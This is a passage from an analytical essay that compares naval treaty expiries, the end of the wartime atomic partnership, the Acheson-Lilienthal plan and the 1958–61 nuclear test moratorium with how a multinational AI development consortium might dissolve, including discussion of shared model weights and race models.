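American intelligence learned of the plans early. NavWeaps, drawing mostly on the historian John Prados, describes a 1936 report from the US naval attaché in Tokyo that Japan had designs for ships of 45,000 to 55,000 tons. The attaché also quoted the navy minister's secret testimony to parliament that in the "coming no-treaty period" Japan could build ships suited to its own needs and would no longer require equal numbers. In January 1938 the next attaché reported two battleships under construction, "of considerably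 greater tonnage than 35,000 tons". His British, French and German colleagues guessed 45,000 tons.

Rivals knew roughly what Japan was building and when, but they underestimated the ships' size and got the guns wrong. NavWeaps notes that Japan deliberately labelled the 18.1-inch guns as 40 cm (15.7-inch) weapons. Japan also hid the ships. Lawyers, Guns & Money's *Yamato* (2023) quotes a 1953 article by a Japanese designer, who recalled that the shipyard launched Musashi early in the morning under heavy guard, having closed the slipway and cut off communications the day before. American estimates got worse for a while. In October 1942, with both ships in service, the Office of Naval Intelligence put them at 35,000 tons.

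### Auxiliary ships that could become carriers

Japan also wanted more aircraft carriers than its 81,000 tons allowed. The Washington treaty forbade preparing merchant ships for conversion into warships, except by strengthening their decks for small guns, but neither treaty forbade this for a navy's own support ships. The London treaty exempted support ships from its limits if they were lightly armed, had a design speed of no more than 20 knots, carried no armour or torpedoes, and could not have aircraft land on them. Members did not have to report laying the keels of exempt ships.

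In December 1934, the month it gave notice, Japan laid down Tsurugizaki. According to *Tsurugisaki*, on the hobby site Valka.cz, the yard could finish her as an oil tanker, a submarine tender or an aircraft carrier. Two seaplane carriers from the same period were similarly convertible, as part of what Haze Gray's *Auxiliary Seaplane Carriers* calls the "Shadow Program". These designs gave Japan latency, the ability to build a forbidden weapon quickly without having built it. An outsider who saw one of these ships would have needed the plans to know what it was for.

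It is harder to judge whether Tsurugizaki was legal. Japan completed the ship as a submarine tender in January 1939, with engines for 29 knots. If the navy intended that speed from the start, the ship didn't qualify for the exemption and probably belonged in the cruiser total. If the navy decided on it after 1936, the treaty limits had already expired.

Japan converted the tender Tsurugizaki into the carrier Shoho, her sister Takasaki into Zuiho, and an older tender, Taigei, into Ryuho. According to the Federation of American Scientists' account, the results of Japan's quick conversions were discouraging. Ryuho's hull was weak, and American bombers hit her during the conversion in 1942. She eventually carried 31 aircraft and had a speed of 26.5 knots.

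Some other ships clearly did break the rules. Japan's Nachi-class cruisers of the late 1920s were at least 1,000 tons over the 10,000-ton limit. Japan laid down the carriers Soryu and Hiryu in 1934 and 1936 and declared each at a little over 10,000 tons, but both were thousands of tons heavier. Italy's battleship Littorio, begun in 1934, was well above the 35,000-ton limit. Weight was the easiest thing to lie about because nobody could measure it from outside. Japan completed the cruisers when the treaty still had years to run, so cheating was not confined to the period just before expiry.

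### The first free day

Britain laid down the battleships King George V and Prince of Wales on 1 January 1937, the first day the London treaty allowed it. The ban applied only to laying keels, so Britain could lawfully spend 1936 choosing a design, placing orders and preparing the shipyards. It did so openly, announcing the two ships in a defence paper in March 1936.

Japan ended the treaties, but it was not the first of the three main powers to start a battleship after they lapsed. It laid down Yamato ten months after Britain laid down its first new battleships. During the last treaty years, Japan had been designing a ship that nobody else was planning, while Britain prepared to start building an ordinary one as soon as the treaties expired.

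### The escalator clause

Before the old treaties expired, the United States, Britain and France signed a replacement, the Second London treaty, in March 1936. Japan had walked out of the conference that January, and Italy did not sign. The new treaty, which NavWeaps reproduces as *Treaty for the Limitation of Naval Armament*, dropped the ratios and the limits on total tonnage. It limited the size and guns of individual ships and required members to announce each year's building program. Members also had to send details of every major ship at least four months before laying its keel.

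The negotiators knew that countries outside the treaty might ignore these limits, so they added an escalator clause that let members exceed a limit if an outsider did. The London treaty of 1930 already had a simpler version, aimed at powers that had not accepted its limits on smaller warships. The United States, Britain and Japan relied partly on that version when they arranged to keep extra tonnage in 1936, according to the U.S. Department of State's *Retention of naval tonnage*.

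Article 25 of the 1936 treaty allowed members to exceed its limits if a non-member authorised, built or acquired a ship above them. A member that felt threatened would first tell the others exactly how far it wanted to depart from the treaty and why. All the members would then consult to try to keep the departures small. Three months after the first notice, every member could exceed the limits for the rest of the treaty's life, unless they had agreed otherwise. Another clause set the maximum gun calibre at 14 inches but raised it to 16 if any of the five Washington powers had not accepted the 14-inch limit by 1 April 1937.

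Japan did not accept the 1936 London treaty's 14-inch limit on battleship guns, and the United States switched its next battleships to 16-inch guns. Britain kept 14-inch guns on the King George V class because a change would have delayed the ships. In February 1938 the treaty's three members, Britain, the United States and France, asked Japan to confirm that it was not building beyond the old limits, and Japan refused. On 30 June they raised the maximum size of a battleship to 45,000 tons.

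The clause worked reasonably well as a substitute for a fixed end. The members stayed within a common limit for as long as they believed others might, and when they stopped believing it they raised the limit together instead of abandoning it. They did so less than eight months after Japan laid Yamato's keel and more than two years before her launch. But they based the new limit on what the attachés in Tokyo had guessed, and Yamato was nearly 20,000 tons heavier. The treaty was also due to expire on 31 December 1942, but Britain and France suspended it when war began in 1939, so nobody learned how its members would have behaved as that date approached.

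### Whether the end date caused the race

Historians disagree about when the naval race began. The U.S. Naval Institute cites Stephen Pelz, who dated it from the failure of the Second London conference and traced it from there to Pearl Harbor. On this view, the lapse of the treaties itself mattered because it removed limits that had restrained all sides. The American program gives this view some support, since Congress was reacting to what Japan might demand at the 1935 conference, which was held only because the treaties were about to expire.

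Other historians look to earlier conflicts within the Japanese navy. Asada (1993), in *The Revolt against the Washington Treaty*, used Japanese naval records to trace growing opposition to arms limits that led to a violent clash over the 1930 treaty. *Lying to Ourselves* likewise describes a "treaty" faction and a "fleet" faction that were often at odds. Fatton (2017), in *Institutional Dynamics, Civil-Military Relations and Japan's 1936 Withdrawal from the Washington System*, asks why the government adopted the navy's 1934 demand for a drastic revision. Warship Projects' *Yamato class genesis* (2018) also traces the Yamato class to the 1930 treaty, several years before the expiry.

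The second reading seems to better explain Japan's decision to leave. The Washington treaty would have stayed in force past 1936 if nobody had acted, so the date alone could not have ended it. Japan left at the earliest moment the text allowed, which suggests its government had been waiting to leave. If the treaty had allowed an exit in 1932, Japan might well have left sooner. Britain and the United States faced the same date but used 1936 to negotiate new limits with each other.

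Because the expiry date was known, Japan knew when an oversized battleship would become legal, Britain knew what day it could lay two keels, and Congress had a reason to bring the fleet up to strength. Both sides also expected to gain from the end of the limits, which is when an end date is most dangerous. The U.S. Naval Institute describes American and British leaders as confident that they would win any race, while Japan's navy minister hoped that better ships would make up for smaller numbers.

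### Shipyards and data centres

The battleships Yamato and Musashi each took more than four years to build. A rival that noticed a new keel had time to debate it, pass a budget and lay down its own ship before the first one put to sea. The two years between Japan's notice and the end of the treaties were less than half the time it took to build either ship.

Data centres are built much faster. Finke, citing figures from the research group Epoch AI, gives 12 months as the shortest planned construction time for a centre that uses a gigawatt of power, and about four months as the fastest completed construction of a frontier facility. A large building site would still be visible, but the time to respond would shrink from years to months. Finke also warns that a fixed expiry would let developers use the remaining time to prepare, and that an agreement might need extra rules for those preparations.

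What happens inside data centres would be harder to see. *Blinded by the Rising Sun*, a thesis on American intelligence between the wars, found that the United States judged Japan's industry accurately but misjudged its technology. Observers of an AI consortium might similarly count a member's chips correctly but miss a better training method. Converting a data centre would also be far easier than converting Tsurugizaki, because a data centre that serves customers could train a forbidden model without being rebuilt.

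## The end of the wartime atomic partnership and the case for equal shares

Unlike the naval powers, which owned their fleets separately and had nothing to divide when their treaties lapsed, a consortium's members would be left with a project they had built and paid for together. The closest precedent is the wartime partnership in which the United States, Britain and Canada developed the atomic bomb. The United States ended it in 1946 and kept nearly all the factories. That same year, advisers to the American government proposed instead that the world's dangerous atomic plants be spread among many countries, so that no country would have a head start if international control failed.

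### The Quebec Agreement

Britain had begun serious work on an atomic bomb early in the war but could not afford the enormous factories it required. In August 1943, Roosevelt and Churchill settled the terms of a joint effort in the *Quebec Agreement*. They promised never to use the bomb against each other, to use it against others only with each other's consent, and to share information with third parties only if both agreed. Canada supplied uranium, hosted a joint laboratory in Montreal and had a seat on the committee that oversaw the work.

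The terms were unequal from the start. Because the United States carried most of the production burden, the fourth clause let the American president decide what commercial benefits Britain would get after the war. The plants were also in the United States, which would keep them if the partners fell out.

The agreement had no end date. *The Baruch Plan* (Wu 1972), a study for Congress, recounts that Roosevelt and Churchill signed a second paper in 1944 that provided for full collaboration after the war. British officials therefore had no end date to prepare for, so the case doesn't show how partners behave as one approaches. It does show how an unequal ending affected the partner that fared worse.

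### Britain shut out

In November 1945 the American, British and Canadian leaders agreed in principle on "full and effective cooperation". General Leslie Groves, who had run the American project, and the British minister Sir John Anderson drafted terms to replace the Quebec Agreement, including its commercial clause, according to minutes published by the State Department. But when Britain pressed for practical help in April 1946, Truman replied that the phrase covered only basic scientific information and refused to help Britain build production plants. According to Wu, the United States refused mainly because the two governments could not keep such an agreement secret under the United Nations Charter, and public talks on controlling atomic energy were about to begin.

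In August Congress passed the Atomic Energy Act, known as the McMahon Act after its sponsor, Senator McMahon. It outlawed the cooperation Britain thought it had been promised. Two leaders had made that promise privately, and Congress had never approved it. Few members even knew that the Quebec Agreement existed, so Congress could end the cooperation without meaning to break a promise.

In January 1947 a small group of British ministers under Clement Attlee secretly decided to build an atomic bomb. They were responding partly to the American refusal, but they also worried about the Soviet Union and about Britain's standing as a great power. Attlee had already announced a national atomic research establishment in October 1945, before the refusal. Britain might well have built a bomb even if the partnership had survived, though probably with American help and more quickly.

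### What the scientists took home

British scientists came home knowing a good deal about the weapon itself. Around twenty of them had worked at Los Alamos, the laboratory in New Mexico that designed the first bombs. One was William Penney, who later led the British weapons program. The group understood implosion, in which shaped explosives squeeze a ball of plutonium until it can sustain an explosive chain reaction.

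They knew much less about making plutonium. The United States had kept almost all of them away from Hanford, the site in Washington State where industrial reactors produced it. British engineers had to design their own reactors and chemical process for extracting plutonium, partly using experience from the joint project in Canada. The first production reactor, at Windscale in north-west England, started in 1950. Britain tested its first bomb on 3 October 1952, in a ship moored off north-western Australia, almost six years after the ministers' decision.

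American officials thought that knowledge alone would help another country fairly little, since most of the work of making a bomb was done in factories. In March 1946 a committee under Dean Acheson estimated that if the United States released the basic information needed for international talks, a well-equipped country five years from a bomb might save up to a year.

Cooperation resumed after Britain tested a hydrogen bomb in 1957, which showed that it could manage alone. In 1958 Congress amended the Atomic Energy Act so that the United States could share weapon designs with allies that had already made substantial progress, and the two governments signed a new agreement that July. A country left out after an AI consortium dissolves could reasonably conclude that it needs to build a rival program before its former partners will cooperate again.

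Canada never built a bomb, although it had uranium, reactor experience and some of the same knowledge as Britain, and the McMahon Act shut it out too. Ending a partnership on unequal terms therefore doesn't force every excluded partner to start a national program. It probably matters more to partners that, like Britain, already want an independent capability.

### Plants in every major country

The opposite proposal came from five consultants to Acheson's committee: David Lilienthal, who chaired the group, the physicist Robert Oppenheimer and three industrial executives. They spent about seven weeks writing *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946), usually called the Acheson-Lilienthal Report. The report proposed an Atomic Development Authority under the United Nations. Only this body would mine uranium, run the plants that made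 bomb material and study atomic explosives. Countries could do safer work under licence, such as making radioactive materials for medicine.

Barnard and colleagues had concluded that inspection alone would fail, because inspectors would have to find out whether a country lawfully running a reactor for electricity was secretly diverting the plutonium. If only the Authority could run such reactors or mine uranium, any other reactor or mine would be a violation, and inspectors would no longer have to judge its owner's intentions.

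A monopoly of this kind raises the problem of who gets the plants if it collapses. The consultants did not think the Authority could defend a plant against the country where it was located, and they considered a United Nations guard little more than a token. They proposed writing a strategic balance into the charter instead. According to *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, the real protection would be that other nations had similar plants and materials on their own territory, so a seizure need not leave them at a disadvantage.

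The argument also depended on other countries having time to respond to a seizure. A seizure would be an unmistakable warning, and the consultants estimated that the country responsible would then need a year or more to make enough weapons to influence a war. To lengthen that period, they proposed keeping stockpiles small, designing the plants to be as harmless as possible, and "denaturing" the fuel, which meant contaminating it so that it still worked in a reactor but not in any known bomb. They thought a country that diverted the denatured fuel from one power reactor might need two or three years to make a few weapons.

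The plan's two parts made up for each other's weaknesses. Equal plants meant the victims of a seizure could catch up, and the slow conversion of fuel into weapons gave them time to do it.

### Why neither side was satisfied

Bernard Baruch, the financier whom Truman chose to present the American proposal, thought the consultants' plan was too weak. His delegation called it a mere warning device. Lilienthal granted that it was one, but he and Acheson replied that absolute security was impossible. Baruch added punishments for violators and insisted that no permanent member of the Security Council should be able to veto them. He also said that the public seemed to have overestimated denaturing as a safety measure. He had reason to doubt it, since Wu found that nobody had demonstrated the principle in practice even by 1972. Without denaturing, the plan would lose much of its promised warning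 time.

The Soviet objections went further. Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, called international ownership of the plants "thoroughly vicious and unacceptable" because it would let foreigners interfere in a country's internal affairs. He refused to give up the veto and thought the proposed inspections were incompatible with sovereignty. The Soviet Union wanted to ban atomic weapons first, destroy all existing ones within three months, and introduce controls afterward.

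The two governments also disagreed about the transition. The final balance would take years to build, and until then the important plants would remain American. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* reassured American readers that if the plan broke down during the transition, the United States would be in "a favorable position". The Soviet government saw this advantage as a reason to refuse. The American delegation never gave a date for destroying its bombs, and the Soviet delegates asked what guarantee there was that the United States would ever destroy them.

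Vannevar Bush, a member of Acheson's committee, had the same worry about the United States. It had sent most of its soldiers home after the war, while the Soviet Union had kept large armies. He argued that if the United States gave up its atomic monopoly in one step, the Soviet Union would be stronger overall even if the two countries had equal atomic plants. Equal shares of one asset can leave two countries unequal in power by removing an advantage that had offset a weakness elsewhere.

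Ten of the twelve members of the United Nations commission approved a version of the American plan in December 1946, and the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The commission's second report, in 1947, kept the idea of distributing plants so that a seizure would bring little military advantage. The Soviet Union tested a bomb in August 1949. The General Assembly suspended the talks that November, and no country ever tried equal shares.

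### What an equal endowment would contain

At the sunset, an equal endowment would give every member of an AI consortium what it needs to continue from the same point as the others. It would have to cover at least four things.

*Model weights* are the numbers that training produces and that make up the finished model. They are the easiest item to share, because every member can have a perfect copy at almost no cost, and the hardest to take back. The wartime knowledge that Britain brought home was useless without a reactor, whereas a country with copied weights needs only enough chips to run them.

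*Training methods* include the code, the data and the records of what worked and what failed. A consortium could copy all of these too, but engineers also learn by running large training jobs, and they can't write down everything they learn. Britain's experience with plutonium suggests that a member with all the records but no operating experience might lose years, or at least months, rediscovering the practical details.

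Chips have to be physically divided, and they need electricity. They also wear out and become obsolete, so shares that were equal on the last day would not stay equal for long. A country that makes chips, or the machines that make them, could replace its share while others waited.

*Trained staff* cannot be divided, because engineers choose where to live and whom to work for. Many would presumably follow the best salaries and the largest computers. The most a consortium could do is rotate people from every member through the important jobs while it still existed.

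Members would also have to agree on what "equal" means. If every country got the same amount, New Zealand would have as many chips as the United States. Shares in proportion to population would favour India and China if they joined, and shares in proportion to investment would preserve the existing order. In MacAskill's draft for Forethought, half of the equity set aside for countries in good standing is divided equally among them and half according to population. That compromise may work for profits, but it would work less well for chips because a small country's share might be too small to train anything important.

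The atomic plan had a somewhat easier task, since a state either has enough plutonium for a bomb or it doesn't. According to *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), scholars tend to regard AI as a general-purpose technology rather than a specific weapon system. Additional computing power is generally still useful, however much a country has, so there is no obvious amount that would make it feel safe.

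### How MacAskill's design divides the project

MacAskill's design divides the data centres and the weights among the founders, an idea borrowed from the atomic plan. The table compares his design with an equal endowment.

| | Equal endowment | MacAskill's draft |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | A usable copy for every member | Each founder holds part of an encrypted copy |
| Training methods | Full records and practical experience for every member | The project owns them, and contracted companies do the work |
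| Chips | Equal computing power, with access to replacements | Half in the United States, half in other founding countries |
| Trained staff | Experienced teams in every member country | No rule on nationality |
| Shut-off switches | Not part of the endowment | Leaders of all founding members have access |

The chips would be divided unequally. If the eight other founders divided their half evenly, each would have just over 6 percent, and the United States would have eight times as much as any of them. The draft treaty would also allow all of that half to be located in one country.

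Nobody could decrypt the weights unless two-thirds of the founders, or six out of nine, agreed. In a footnote to Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*, MacAskill suggests a method called Shamir's Secret Sharing. For example, to let any two of three people recover a key, someone draws a random straight line whose height at zero is the key and gives each person a different point on the line. Two points determine the line, and therefore the key, but one point reveals nothing because it is compatible with every possible key. For six founders out of nine, the line becomes a curve that takes six points to determine.

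This method gives the founders equal power to block access, but it doesn't guarantee them an equal endowment. If the project ended in a quarrel and fewer than six founders agreed to decrypt the model, nobody would have the weights. If exactly six agreed, they could decrypt it and leave the other three with nothing. The method also conflicts with the voting rules, under which releasing the weights is a major decision that the United States can block with its 52 percent of the votes. Any six of the other founders would hold enough of the key to release the weights without its consent.

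Encryption also protects the weights best while nobody is using them, because a computer has to decrypt them, at least inside its chips, to run or improve the model. Whoever controls the building and the staff would then have the best chance of copying them, and half of the computing power would be in the United States.

The shut-off switches are meant to deter an American takeover, and MacAskill thinks the United States might refuse them. He proposes a milder version in which each founder owns some of the chips and can destroy its own if it thinks the others are cheating. If a founder's chips were in its own country, destroying them would mostly hurt that founder. The threat would restrain the United States only if its allies owned a large share of the chips on American soil.

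MacAskill wants to prevent any one country from controlling superintelligence, and he gives the United States the largest share because he doubts it would join otherwise. But if the project ended and its assets stayed where they were, the result would resemble the situation in 1946 more than the balance the consultants wanted.

### The case for equality

With equal shares of the weights, methods and chips, a state would lose less by trusting the wrong partner. If a rival started development early, a state that already had its share could start too. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a selfish state needs less trust in its partner to cooperate when it would lose less by being cheated. Each state would therefore have less reason to prepare secretly in the consortium's last years or to break away before the others did.

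Equal shares would also reduce suspicion of the leader. Otherwise, as the sunset approached, a consortium's small members would know that the largest member was about to inherit most of the project. Britain's ministers did not know in 1943 how the wartime partnership would end. If they had, they might have insisted on a plant of their own, or kept some of their best people at home.

### Close rivals in a race

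Equal members might still race each other. In *Racing to the Precipice*, an early model of AI competition, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) found that races are most dangerous when the competitors are close together.

In the model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability *c* and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A team's payoff is 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival wins safely. Here *e* measures enmity. At 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

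Suppose everyone knows everyone's capability and the leader is ahead of the second team by a gap Δ. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the second team can overtake it only by cutting its own safety to just below *s* − Δ. Winning that way is worth about *s* − Δ to the second team, while letting the leader win is worth *s*(1 − *e*). The second team therefore does better by overtaking if *s* is greater than Δ/*e*. The highest safety the leader can choose without giving the second team a reason to overtake is Δ/*e*, or 1 if Δ/*e* is greater than 1.

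With maximum enmity, a lead of 0.5 allows the leader a safety level of 50 percent, and a lead of 0.1 allows only 10 percent. With no lead, any enmity reduces the safety level to zero and makes disaster certain. Equal shares push the lead towards zero. They may also reduce enmity between the members, which is why Armstrong and colleagues recommend sharing technology and merging projects. But safety depends on the ratio of the lead to the enmity, so sharing makes the race safer only if it reduces enmity proportionally more than it reduces the lead.

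The number of teams also matters. The table shows the probability of disaster, calculated from the model's formulas, when capabilities vary at random between 0 and 1.

| Teams | Enmity 1, capabilities unknown | Enmity 1, capabilities public | Enmity 0.5, capabilities unknown | Enmity 0.5, capabilities public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 67% | 0% | 42% |
| 5 | 80% | 83% | 60% | 67% |
| 9 | 89% | 90% | 78% | 80% |

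In the "unknown" case, teams don't know even their own capability, and they take fewer risks because none of them knows that a rival is just behind. Former consortium members would know a great deal about one another because they had worked with the same models and staff. They would also differ less in capability than the teams in the table. If capabilities varied only between 0 and 0.2, two teams with maximum enmity would face a 90 percent risk without information and 93 percent with it.

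I wouldn't read these percentages as forecasts, because the teams in the model choose their level of safety only once, cannot watch or punish one another, and cannot agree to stop. Stafford and Trager (2022), in *The IAEA Solution*, a preliminary paper, criticise models of this kind because they are static and have a finite, known endpoint. Real competitors can respond as the race develops, and how long it lasts depends on what they do. The model also assumes a race, whereas equal members of a former consortium might decide not to start one.

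### Splitting one project into many

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) give a similar warning for a different reason in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*. They modelled firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. In their model, if a fixed pool of resources is split among more firms, the industry as a whole spends more of it on speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to be catastrophic.

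Dissolving a consortium into equal national projects would be a split of this kind, at least at first, because the same chips and engineers would be divided among more countries. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also found a critical number of firms below which a firm can expect to gain from achieving AGI. Above that number, firms keep racing even though they expect AGI to make them worse off. Like Fudenberg and Koh's models, this one is about companies and leaves out the other motives governments have.

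Stafford and Trager are more optimistic about sharing, but of a more limited kind. In their model, the leader gives a laggard some of its discoveries, and the laggard agrees not to pursue the most dangerous technology. Money often fails to buy the same restraint. A laggard that takes one large payment can go on racing, and a leader that pays in instalments will stop once the laggard can no longer catch up. Shared technology keeps the laggard close enough to resume the race if the leader breaks the deal.

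They find that when the prize for winning is large, such a bargain can prevent a race only if the gap is neither too large nor too small. This suggests that the smaller members of a consortium should leave with enough to remain a credible threat, but complete equality may go too far, because a leader with a moderate advantage still has something to offer in return for restraint. It is hard to see how a consortium would measure that gap, or persuade any member to sign an agreement that puts it in second place.

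### Less time to respond

Equal shares would also leave less time to respond to a breakout. A member that already has the frontier model needs almost no time to catch up, so the others might have to react within weeks. They would also have more members to watch. If each of nine countries had an independent 2 percent chance of a breakout in a given year, the chance of at least one would be about 17 percent.

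The atomic consultants could accept this because a country that seized a plant still had a year or more of work ahead of it, but one that seized a data centre containing usable weights could start using them the same day. Its rivals could do the same, which would protect them from falling behind but wouldn't stop the race.

A consortium could try to copy the slow half of the 1946 plan as well. It might give every member an older model that is useful but well understood, and encrypt or destroy the newest one. Members would then start as equals behind the frontier, and each would need time and a large, visible training run to reach it. But the staff would remember how they built the newest model and could probably do it faster the second time.

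## The nuclear test moratorium of 1958 to 1961

A consortium might not last until its agreed end, because one member could prepare in secret and leave when it was ready. The nuclear test moratorium ended this way. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain tested no nuclear weapons from November 1958 to August 1961, although no treaty required them to stop and no inspectors checked that they had. Then the Soviet government announced that it would resume testing, and within two days it had begun its largest series of tests so far.

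### Separate promises

On 22 August 1958 President Eisenhower offered to stop testing for a year from 31 October while the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union negotiated a permanent ban. Britain joined the offer, according to the UN's nuclear agency, the IAEA. William Ogle, a senior scientist in the American test program, describes what followed in *An Account of the Return to Nuclear Weapons Testing* (1985), published by the US Energy Department. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, accepted the date for the talks but not the halt, and his scientists continued testing until 3 November. Eisenhower said this released the United States from its offer, but he kept to it.

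Eisenhower extended the American pledge not to test once, to the end of 1959, and then let it lapse. From January 1960 the United States considered itself free to test and promised only to announce any resumption in advance. TIME's *The Atom* (1960) ran under the headline "Freedom to Test". The Soviet government had promised not to test unless the Western powers did.

The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union did not resume testing when the American pledge not to test expired. They were still negotiating a test ban, and whoever tested first would be blamed for the radioactive fallout. Each side probably held off because it preferred the other to go first.

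France had not promised to stop testing, and it exploded its first bomb in the Algerian Sahara in February 1960 and its fourth in April 1961. The Soviet negotiator accused the Americans and British of prolonging the talks to give France time for these tests, and he warned that further French tests might compel the Soviet Union to resume its own.

By then the talks were close to failure. The United States and Britain wanted up to 20 inspections a year in each country and later came down to 12. The Soviet Union offered three and wanted a veto over the body that would run them. Neither side could be sure that the other wasn't testing underground. In August 1961 a panel of scientists told President Kennedy that secret Soviet tests were feasible, but that there was no evidence to show whether any had taken place.

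### The Soviet series

Moscow radio announced on 30 August 1961 that the Soviet Union would resume nuclear testing. The State Department's *Editorial Note* on that evening records that American officials learned of the announcement beforehand through intelligence channels and began to draft a statement, which the White House released two hours after the broadcast. The warning came too late for them to prepare a test.

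The Soviet Union resumed testing on 1 September. In his foreword to Ogle's account, John Foster counts 45 tests in 65 days, or one every 35 hours. Fourteen were above a megaton, the force of a million tons of TNT. The bomb tested on 30 October is still the largest ever exploded. Foster gives its yield as 63 megatons, but historians now generally accept about 50.

The State Department's *Implications of the Soviet Resumption of Nuclear Testing* (1961), an intelligence estimate from the first week of the series, judged that Soviet leaders had decided to resume testing "probably in late July". It also judged that crews had been preparing the test sites for many months in case the order came. The physicist Andrei Sakharov, however, recalled in his memoirs that Khrushchev had already told a meeting of weapons scientists on 10 July that they would resume testing in the autumn.

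Even if the decision was made on the date Sakharov gives, the first explosion came only 53 days later. That is very little time to organise 45 tests from scratch, so the analysts were probably right about the earlier work. If so, preparation began before the decision. A spy who saw the test sites in the spring of 1961 would have found crews at work but could not have learned whether Khrushchev meant to resume testing, because Khrushchev may not have known yet.

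If Sakharov's date is right, Khrushchev was lying when he told Kennedy's disarmament adviser, John McCloy, at the end of July that his scientists were pressing him to test and that he had so far held them off.

### Berlin, France and the scientists

The American analysts saw two main Soviet motives for resuming nuclear tests. Soviet weapons designers had gone almost three years without a test, and they wanted to work on missile defences, very large bombs and lighter ones. Khrushchev was also trying to force the Western powers to accept a new status for West Berlin, and a display of aircraft and a larger military budget had not moved them. The analysts concluded that the military reasons had built up gradually and that Berlin was the deciding factor. Khrushchev gave McCloy a similar account, saying that his scientists favoured a 100-megaton bomb and that the Berlin crisis had strengthened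 their case.

The estimate doesn't list the French tests as a motive. They were a useful excuse but probably not the cause, since France had held its most recent test four months before the announcement and the Soviet Union had not resumed testing after the first three.

### Whether it was cheating

Kennedy thought the Soviet Union had fooled the United States by preparing to test while its diplomats negotiated. TIME's *Nikita Khrushchev* (1961) accused the Soviet leader of resuming tests first after vowing for months that he would not.

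The Soviet Union broke no agreement when it resumed testing in 1961. The United States had claimed the freedom to test for twenty months, and the Soviet government gave public notice before its first explosion, as Eisenhower had promised to do. No government had promised not to prepare for tests. Khrushchev had promised not to resume before the Western powers did, and he broke that promise unless France, which had tested in 1960, counted as a Western power, as it did on a literal reading. It seems fairest to call the resumption bad faith but not a violation. Members of a consortium could have a similar dispute if they let their treaty lapse and kept following it out of habit, because nobody would have written down what they could still expect of each other.

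The Americans had also prepared, though less thoroughly. By August 1961 Nevada had eight or ten underground sites that could take a full-scale test. According to Ogle, the Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the weapons program, built them "under the guise of" readiness, research on detecting explosions, and studies of weapons effects. General Austin Betts, who headed the commission's military division, had orders to do nothing the press might notice. He saw no way to drill the vertical shafts one laboratory wanted discreetly, so they were not drilled. Even so, reporters toured the site in July and wrote about the tunnels.

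### How long the American reply took

The United States tested underground on 15 September, two weeks after the first Soviet explosion. It could test this soon partly by luck, because other projects in Nevada, such as nuclear rocket engines and the use of nuclear explosions for digging, had kept crews and contractors together. The test was also largely for show. Betts told the laboratories that meeting the date was more important than the measurements.

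The organisation that tested bombs in the atmosphere over the Pacific had no similar protection. In January 1960 the Defense Department decided that it no longer needed to be able to resume testing there within twelve months. The task force for overseas tests disbanded in June 1961. On 16 August, two weeks before the Soviet broadcast, the Air Force closed its own unit for atmospheric testing.

On 24 April 1962, almost eight months after the first Soviet explosion, Kennedy ordered the Pacific tests to begin. Some of that delay was political. In September 1961 officials had thought they could explode small devices in the air over Nevada within weeks and larger ones overseas after at least three months. High-altitude tests took longest because they needed rockets. An Air Force supply office reported that it had "literally scraped the bottom of the barrel" to find four rockets. One of these tests,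 Bluegill, succeeded only at the fourth attempt, in October 1962.

Officials in the Carter administration judged the moratorium more harshly. The State Department's *Paper Prepared by the Special Coordination Committee Working Group on Nuclear Testing* claims that well over a year passed before the United States could hold any significant test of a new design. That seems too pessimistic, since the Pacific series tested weapons that the laboratories had designed during the moratorium. Robert Thorn of the Los Alamos laboratory made a stronger complaint to Congress in 1985, saying that the weapons program had lost many people. He added that later tests had exposed faults in several weapons. He was arguing for continued testing, so he had a reason to stress the damage.

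### The 1963 safeguards

Few American officials wanted to repeat the moratorium. In October 1961 the chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, Glenn Seaborg, opposed another halt without controls, according to the list of papers in the State Department's *October 1961*. In July 1963, according to the Arms Control Association, Khrushchev avoided the dispute over inspections by offering to ban tests only in the atmosphere, in space and under water, where they could be detected without inspectors. The Limited Test Ban Treaty followed within weeks.

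The Joint Chiefs of Staff explained their position in *JCS Statement on the Three-Environment Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*. The treaty allowed a member to leave on 90 days' notice, but they feared that the Soviet Union would leave abruptly and start a full series of tests, as it had when it broke the moratorium in 1961. They supported the treaty on four conditions, known as the safeguards. The United States would continue testing underground, maintain strong weapons laboratories, stay ready to resume atmospheric tests promptly, and improve its ability to detect violations. Kennedy gave the Senate written assurances on these points. The Congressional Research Service's *Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty* credits those assurances with winning over the Republican leader, and the Senate approved the treaty by 80 votes to 19.

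The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy's *AEC Supplemental Authorizing Legislation, Fiscal Year 1964* (1963), a congressional hearing record, gives the cost of staying ready to test. The Atomic Energy Commission expected to spend $121.2 million over three years on aircraft, rockets, instruments and Pacific bases, then $20 million to $25 million a year to keep them ready. The Defense Department was spending about $42 million more on construction. The annual upkeep would be only about 3 percent of the commission's 1964 operating costs for its weapons program.

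### How readiness decayed

| Year | Time needed to resume atmospheric tests |
|---|---|
| 1961–62 | Almost 8 months in practice |
| 1963 | Targets of 2 months for weapons already in stock, 3 for new designs and 6 for tests of weapons effects |
| 1965 | 2 months achieved for bombs dropped from aircraft and some missile launches |
| 1970 | 5 to 6 months planned for the first new designs, 12 to 14 for high-altitude tests |
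| 1976 | President Ford drops the word "promptly" from the safeguard |
| 1993 | Congress bars any spending on the capability |

The decline began with a budget cut in October 1969. The Atomic Energy Commission's *Nevada Operations Office Planning Directive for Off-Continent Activities* (1970) lists the results. The commission halved its contractor support, ended joint exercises with the military and sold or gave away vehicles and construction machinery. It lent most of the buildings at one Hawaiian base to other agencies, including the Post Office, and kept the right to take them back.

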